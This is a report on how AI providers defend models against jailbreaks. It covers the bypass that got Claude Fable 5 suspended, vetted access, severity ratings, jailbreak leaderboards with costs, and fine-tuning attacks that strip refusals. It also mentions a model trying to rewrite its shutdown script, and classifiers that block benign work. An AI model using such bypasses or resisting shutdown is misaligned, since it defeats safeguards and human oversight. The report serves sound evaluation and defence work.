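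A provider can close the accounts of people who keep attacking its model, but a person should review the flagged exchanges first because most classifier alarms are false. Someone who loses an account can open another with a new email address. Identity checks make that harder, but few people would want to show a passport to use a chatbot, so the checks suit access to risky abilities better than ordinary accounts.

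Providers also ask outsiders to report jailbreaks privately, which gives them time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it. Anthropic has run a bounty programme with HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws, for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet deployed. It later opened another HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, after one such jailbreak had led to the model's withdrawal.

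### The bypass that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable was open to everyone, while Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Early tests of Fable's safeguards looked good. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an outside partner had tried 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model had not complied with any harmful single-message request to plan an attack, develop an exploit or evade defences. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.)

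Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls to both models on June 12. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, three days after releasing them.

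Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. On June 26, the government let Mythos 5 return to a set of US organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

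Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that the model may occasionally give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and an attacker who varies it may succeed more often. But an attacker who repeats it unchanged, with a 1% chance each time, would need 100 attempts on average to get past the classifier once, leaving about 99 blocked requests in the provider's logs. An imperfect filter is therefore more useful when the provider monitors the account.

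### How much did the bypass give attackers?

Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, suspending Fable did little to stop attackers, who could have got the same help by downloading Kimi and running it without any provider keeping logs.

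Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and they covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. They don't show whether someone could have extended the technique to flaws that only Fable could find. Anthropic also describes what the technique unlocked as routine defensive work. That description fits the search for vulnerabilities better than the exploit, because Anthropic's published rules list exploit development among the activities that Fable's classifiers should block. The better argument for calling the demonstration harmless is that many weaker models could write the exploit.

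### The safety margin

The dispute partly reflects how Anthropic sets its classifiers. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block |
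| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware, studying security logs | Allow |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

Anthropic calls the blocked low-risk requests, along with some benign ones, a safety margin. The company knows these requests are probably harmless but blocks them so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for risk, and a jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that it scores 60 instead of its usual 85. If the classifier blocks everything above 70, the disguised request gets through. Lowering the threshold to 40 stops it but also blocks every harmless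 request that scores between 40 and 70.

A jailbreak that lowers the score only slightly may therefore unlock only requests within the margin, not more harmful ones. Anthropic says all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 were of this kind. It distinguishes them from universal jailbreaks and from narrow ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model because it wanted to release the model's other abilities quickly and could refine the classifiers later.

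The service tells users when it passes a blocked request to a weaker model (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests). False positives are less annoying with this fallback because the user usually still gets an answer. An attacker also gets an answer, but only from a model without Fable's most dangerous abilities.

The fallback model still needs good safeguards of its own. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, the September version, ran on the fallback model. Sending suspicious requests to a weaker model limits the damage an attacker can do with its answers, but that model may be easier to manipulate.

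### What blocked users lose

Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with false positives must be lower. But an average over all users is a poor guide to the rate for people whose work falls inside the blocked subjects.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's safeguards cut its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Much of that drop probably comes from counting blocked questions as wrong, because even Claude Opus 4, which is much older than the fallback model, scored higher than 55.56%. A user who received the fallback model's answers would see a smaller drop.

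On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. Its overall score was 22.0%, which implies the safeguards intervened on about 15% of tasks. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Kelly, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

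Biology users were affected more at first, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in tests. For this update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. It also checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

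Doctors and nurses could now get more help with clinical tasks, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable was unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic uses the blood-pressure drug captopril to show why legitimate requests are hard to tell from harmful ones. Its developers isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so an early request from such a project could look much like a poisoner's.

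The safeguards have continued to loosen. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports Anthropic's early figures for Fable 5.2, released in November. It blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. But the figures count every block, so they don't show how much of the drop came from fewer mistaken blocks. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and the newer Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests.

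### Vetted access for people the classifiers block

CovertSwarm, a company that tests clients' security by attacking their systems, objected soon after Fable's launch that the 5% figure missed the point. Its *Claude Fable 5* argues that for anyone doing security work, "that 5% is the job." Attackers can look elsewhere for help, while defenders who follow the rules lose access to the best model.

Better classifiers can't fully resolve this objection. Anthropic accepts that the high-risk category includes the everyday work of security professionals. A penetration tester who has the system owner's permission may send the same request as a criminal who doesn't. The text of the request can't prove permission, so the provider needs to know who is asking.

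Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program uses identity and evidence of legitimate work to decide who gets looser safeguards. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked one morning and approved through the programme that afternoon. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access in October, all of which include Mythos. The company acknowledged that its generally available models still blocked most cybersecurity work.

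| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
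| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes how applicants are checked. An individual must have a government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration details and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm might show a professional accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access.

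Approved members still face limits. No level of access permits mass destruction of data, extortion or denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access. By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data and have people review automated alarms. The programme leaves the biology safeguards in place, so Anthropic runs a separate programme for life scientists.

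Once a provider vets users, attackers can try to steal an approved account instead of jailbreaking the public model. Justin Beals, head of the security company Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations cleared to use these tools "become high-value targets", and that access needs continuous checks. Anthropic now makes approved organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days. Red Team and Specialized members must also run background checks and use devices that the organisation controls. From December 15, 2026, even the lowest level will require phishing-resistant login. These measures reduce the risk from stolen accounts, but they can't prevent a trusted employee from misusing their access.

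The programme also does little for a company that wants to build a security product for others. An approved firm can apply to use Claude on a client's behalf, provided its staff review the results. It can't yet offer a product in which customers write their own prompts, because Anthropic would be loosening safeguards for people it hadn't vetted.

On April 30, 2026, OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In June, at the US government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, but said that government control of access shouldn't become the long-term default. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that such programmes give AI companies a say in which defenders can use the best tools. A small firm that isn't approved may therefore lose business to a competitor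 with no better staff.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The Fable 5 episode showed that governments and developers had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from one that justified withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

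The scale adds up scores for four features of a jailbreak:

- Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation depends on how much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

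The total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if the provider has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak rates CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates this with a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, no other tool could find the flaw, so the jailbreak would have given attackers something valuable and received a higher rating. Today every security scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the same jailbreak rates CJS-0. At the other end of the scale, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which Anthropic rates CJS-4.

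By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's bypass would probably sit at or near the bottom of the scale, because weaker models could do the same things. Rating jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding what to fix urgently, but the company that drafted the scale had just had a model suspended over a jailbreak it considered minor. Also, if two developers each dismiss a jailbreak because the other's model can do the same, neither has a reason to fix it. A capable open-weight model lowers the rating too, even though it makes the dangerous ability more widely available.

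For the most serious jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

### When the weights are already public

The developer of an open-weight model can fix a jailbreak by training the model further and publishing a corrected version. It can also stop distributing the old files and ask hosting companies to switch to the new ones. But existing copies will keep working as before, including modified versions that others have built from them, and people who want to misuse the model have a reason to keep the old version.

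| Response | Closed model | Open-weight model on a host's service | Privately run copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs for earlier misuse | The provider can | The host can | Only the person running it can |
| Ban a user | The provider can | The host can, from its own service | Nobody can |
| Add a new classifier | The provider can, for everyone | The host can, for its own users | Only if the person running it agrees |
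| Replace the weights | The provider can, for everyone | The host can, for its own users | Only if the person running it agrees |
| Withdraw the model | The provider can | The host can, from its own service | Nobody can |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with nearly everything they said. OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the problem, then restored the previous version of the model within days of the update. Users didn't have to install anything. The problem wasn't related to jailbreaks, but a provider can use the same method to reverse an update that weakens refusals.

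If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss, it could publish better weights but couldn't replace the copies people had already downloaded. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that it can't add safeguards to those copies or revoke access to them.

A public correction may even help attackers. Anthropic notes that attackers sometimes build exploits by studying a security patch to learn what was wrong with the earlier version. Corrected weights could similarly alert people to a weakness in the old ones. For refusals, though, this may add little danger, since anyone with the weights can usually fine-tune the refusals away without knowing a jailbreak. A correction is most useful to hosts and to companies that run the model for their own customers, because they want the safeguards to work and will probably install it.

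The provider's power to withdraw a closed model can also disrupt the work of customers who rely on it. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, companies that had built on it lost access for 19 days, even if they had no interest in cybersecurity. A company running Kimi K2.7 on its own servers could have carried on working.

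## How much harder are closed models to jailbreak in tests?

Experts need hours to jailbreak the best-defended closed models but only minutes to jailbreak the worst-defended, about as long as they need for an open-weight model. Some providers have put far more work into their safeguards than others. Outside testers have measured how much harder some models are to jailbreak mainly by timing experts or adding up what an attack costs.

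### Expert time, from ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests safeguards by attacking them, often in partnership with the developer. It looks for universal jailbreaks that elicit answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers models released up to October 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as the institute's first public overview of two years of testing. By the time the report came out, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had attacked.

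The first row of the table comes from that report. The other two come from *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute. Davies gave rounded times and did not name the models.

| What the institute compared | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, both on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
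| One model, on other harms and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
| Recent models from two providers, both on biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

The ten-minute attack on the older model used a publicly known weakness. For the newer model, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which worked about as well as the old one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. This is real progress, but the comparison covers only two models, in one of the most heavily defended subjects.

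The second row shows that progress can be narrow. Companies have built extra safeguards for a small set of biological requests, but for everything else the same model may have little protection beyond its refusal training. So a system card can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse while users post screenshots of the model saying something vile.

FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that published the talk, summarised it as showing that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies did not give that figure in the talk, and said only that there had been "much, much less progress" where attackers can change the weights. The UK AI Security Institute reported that open-weight models took far less time to jailbreak than well-defended closed models, but about as long as less well-defended ones. The figure of 15 therefore probably compares an open-weight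 model with a well-defended closed one. If that closed model took five hours, the open-weight model would have taken about 20 minutes, which is between the easier cases in the table.

### Do smarter models resist better?

Many researchers once hoped that models would become hard to jailbreak simply by getting better at recognising what a user was trying to do. The institute tested this with data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. It compared each model's average resistance to a selection of those attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions.

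In a straight-line fit, general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies acknowledged a slight upward trend but said it was tiny next to the fortyfold difference in expert time, which came from deliberate work on classifiers and training.

GPQA is a narrow measure of capability, and the competition covered many kinds of request, so the result might not hold for biological misuse alone. Still, greater capability can make a model harder to defend, because an attacker can converse with it in a code or language that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret.

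### Fifteen hundred attacks on four closed models

In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a public leaderboard that tested models from four companies against the same attacks. For these tests, described in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half were less technical but openly harmful.

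The team assembled 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known jailbreaking techniques. An experienced attacker chose the combinations for another 500. To save money, they tested each attack in three stages:

1. They tried it on 8 goals in each domain and kept it for a domain if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different goals from the domain, again requiring half.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 goals and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

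The table gives the number of attacks that were universal in at least one domain, followed by two measures of cost for the random attacks.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 chosen by the expert | Average spend per jailbreak found | Modelled cost, chemical | Modelled cost, biological | Modelled cost, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $206 |
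| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 | Over $14,200 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok. The expert did not tailor them to any one model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

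All four models are closed and were tested through their developers' APIs, so the developers of Grok and Gemini were free to run the same kinds of safeguard as Anthropic and OpenAI. Closed access makes strong safeguards possible, but developers still have to build them. Timm and colleagues credit the two strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and they found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either. Newer models aren't necessarily safer. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3 but was at least as vulnerable as its predecessor in the other four domains.

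The unevenness also limits what one careful provider can achieve. If Claude refuses a request, the user can try Grok, so Claude's safeguards matter only if Claude could have given much better help than Grok.

### What the $14,000 figure means

The average spend is simply what FAR.AI paid to test a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The modelled cost estimates what an attacker would pay to find just one:

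$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \big[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\big] \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \times R$$

Here *c̄* is the average price of one attempt. The attacker first tries each attack on *K*₁ = 8 requests, and the share that pass, *s̄*, go on to a full test on *K* = 103 requests. The pool contains |*V*| attacks, and *w*ᵥ is the chance that attack *v* passes both tests. *R* raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

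Suppose an attempt costs $0.20 and a tenth of the attacks pass the quick test. Each attack then needs an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts. If 20 attacks in 1,000 would pass both tests, the attacker must test about 50 attacks to find one that does. That takes 875 attempts and costs $175, assuming no near-copies among the attacks.

When no attack works, the sum in the formula is close to zero and the cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues replace the sum with 3, using a standard statistical rule: if something never happens in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. The $14,200 is therefore a lower bound that depends on how hard FAR.AI searched. Claude in chemistry and Grok in biology both get this figure, so it doesn't show which is safer. Timm and colleagues also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software and picks attacks at random.

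FAR.AI describes the spread between models as more than a hundredfold. Dividing $14,200 by Grok's $58 gives about 245, but this mixes the two measures of cost. Using modelled costs throughout, Grok was at least 139 times cheaper to break than the strongest models in chemistry and at least 69 times cheaper in cyber. Gemini was at least 46 times cheaper in chemistry and at least 24 times cheaper in cyber. The gap is therefore very large, but a hundredfold difference is firmly established only for Grok and only in some domains.

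The biology results need more caution. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that $58 was enough to draw harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak in biology for that model. The zeros in biology may be partly due to grading errors. In a sample of responses checked by people, the automatic grader had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks, compared with 11% in cyber. If it missed a third everywhere, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate probably varies, though, since ten attacks did pass the threshold on Grok 4.3.

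Grading errors are less likely to explain the strong results of Claude and GPT. People read 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks.

### Models released since July

Closed models also differ widely in other companies' tests. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 of them with single messages and succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model. F5 (2026), another security vendor, added Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 to its security ranking in August. Fable ranked first and Grok last, consistent with FAR.AI's results.

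The most recent results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers models released in November 2026. It gives the chance that one attempt at a jailbreak gets help with a weapon:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model is still the weakest of the three, but the gap is much smaller than the one FAR.AI found between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That doesn't prove that Google has caught up, because the tests define success differently. Gray Swan counts a single attempt that breaks the model, while FAR.AI required an attack to work on three-quarters of a domain.

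Gray Swan also ran a public contest from November 16 to 27 in which people attacked 24 models without being told which was which. Attempts succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

### Attackers who adjust, and the price of their time

FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance. Some included a scripted follow-up message, but none changed in response to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them against every model and goal would have cost too much, but they note that these can be particularly effective against the strongest defences. The UK institute's experts do adapt their attacks, which may be why they broke everything they tried while FAR.AI found no jailbreaks for two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the institute's 2025 report predates both models, so it doesn't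 show how they would have fared against its experts. There is still reason for caution, because outside experts eventually found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's own tests of an earlier classifier system.

In Cisco's tests, single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4. When attacks continued over several turns, those rates rose to 11.2% and 24.7%. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast rose by more than 54 percentage points, while three Amazon models were harder to break over several turns than with a single message. A ranking based on one kind of attack may therefore be wrong for another.

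Hours are also hard to convert into dollars. FAR.AI's costs are charges for using the models, and exclude the labour of building the attack software. The institute's times exclude those charges and the years its experts spent learning their trade. If an expert charged $200 an hour, seven hours would cost $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200. The two tests didn't use the same models, so both figures could be right, but the gap shows why FAR.AI's minimum is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would have to spend.

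FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a jailbreak that produces detailed but wrong instructions could count as a success, although the team cites research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer reduce the accuracy of the most capable models by much.

### With the filters on or off

Someone testing a closed model through its API usually sees only the combined effect of the model and its filters. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had access that let it test the model without some of its filters before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade biological screening. An early version rarely refused with the biology classifiers off, while the versions with all the safeguards intended for the public always refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI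 supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

Both results are correct. The test with filters on measures what an ordinary user could get, while the test with filters off measures what an attacker could get after bypassing the classifiers or stealing the weights. A tester with only the public API would have missed the weakness.

Testers sometimes turn safeguards off to find out what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports such testing for attacks on a simulated company network, and warns that the results don't reflect the public versions. The results therefore don't measure jailbreak resistance.

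Results for closed models also go out of date, because providers can change a model's safeguards at any time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeats the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most scores barely changed between October 6 and November 5, but one Anthropic model answered about 37% of harmless questions on the first date and 57% on the second. Tests of downloaded weights don't have this problem, because anyone can rerun them on the same file years later.

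### Prompting one model, retraining another

Closed models are hard to compare with open-weight ones because the easiest attack on each is different. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) tested both kinds against prompt attacks. In August, the open-weight Nemotron-3 Ultra scored 94.65 on its security index, almost the same as Claude Opus 5 at 94.68, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 93.18. These results suggest that open-weight developers can train models to resist prompt attacks well, but they don't measure resistance to fine-tuning.

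Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) comes closer to the conditions real attackers would face. This index, launched on December 1, tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This setup fairly represents misuse of private copies, but not misuse through a service that hosts an open-weight model behind good filters. The index also leaves out retraining.

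Researchers who do study retraining use different measures. TamperBench, for example, scored how harmful a model's replies became after an attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed attempts to remove knowledge from a model. The same update reports that skilled attackers using prompts succeeded within ten tries about half the time. These two results can't be compared directly because one counts training examples and the other counts prompts.

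Casper and colleagues estimated that a long fine-tuning attack costs tens of dollars, which is close to FAR.AI's figure of $58 for Grok 4.5. This suggests that a poorly defended closed model is roughly as cheap to break as an open-weight one, and the institute found something similar when it timed its experts. But these costs leave out other differences. An attacker who fine-tunes also needs suitable examples and hardware that can run the model, while one who uses an API risks losing the account.

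*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a shared system for rating individual jailbreaks, like the one used for software flaws. The ratings would make reports about different closed models easier to compare, but they wouldn't measure how easily someone can retrain a model.

The institute's measure of expert time is the closest to a common measure, because the goal for both kinds of model is to get answers almost as accurate as those of a model without safeguards. Even so, 20 minutes of work on an open-weight model achieves more than 20 minutes on a closed one, because no provider can block the result later.

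## How do these limits shape what a developer releases?

Anthropic could improve Fable 5's safeguards after releasing it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that for copies people have already downloaded, so before release it has to estimate what people could do with the model after changing it.

### Judging the model an attacker could make

A safety test of a closed model can cover the whole system that customers will use, including its filters. The same test on an open-weight model shows only what people would get if they ran it unmodified. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend measuring the most that a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning. Tse and Galeev work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

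Few attackers could do that fine-tuning themselves, but they may not need to, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the resulting model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer therefore can't rely on refusals to stop even beginners.

Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones. A company that tests only the version it plans to publish, with its safeguards in place, could get a reassuring result from a model that is more dangerous than its last one. Tse and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for closed ones.

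### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models in general.

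Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and this kind of training could preserve general ability.

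The researchers then tried to make gpt-oss better at biology. They let it browse the web during training because browsing had substantially raised earlier models' scores on similar tests. The training data included public biology questions, OpenAI's own datasets, and laboratory protocols in which another model, o3, had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. The researchers created these faulty protocols because, in early experiments, gpt-oss had trailed human experts most at finding such mistakes.

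The closed model for comparison in biology was a version of o3 that did not refuse, a stand-in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. The open models for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, as published.

| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
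|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed, using unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

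SecureBio ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, and it stayed below o3 on every test. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as mismanaging time or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but so many attempts on a live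 system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the score gpt-oss had before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release would add at most a little to the biological abilities available to the public, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

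The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, which would probably have scored higher with the same treatment, so the comparison was conservative. The estimate of gpt-oss's own worst case is less secure, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and the team did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The margin in biology may also have been thin. SecureBio's tests put the fine-tuned model level with o3, and in July 2025 OpenAI had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry.

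### Tests by other developers

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American company Thinking Machines has since reported a similar but narrower test of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and cybersecurity tasks. They did about as well as existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, but it gave no scores. The report describes only the removal of refusals, whereas OpenAI also tried to increase its model's dangerous abilities. The result is therefore better evidence about the risk from a moderately skilled attacker than from a well-funded one.

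DeepSeek published a risk policy on December 3, 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that when the company tests a model it plans to publish, it will remove the filters that protect its own service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that hosting a model and publishing its weights will need separate approvals. This distinction matters because, in a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

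The policy sorts models into tiers in each of four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass on the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Further analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
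| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Evidence of an adequate margin between the remaining risk and an unacceptable outcome, plus the committee's approval |

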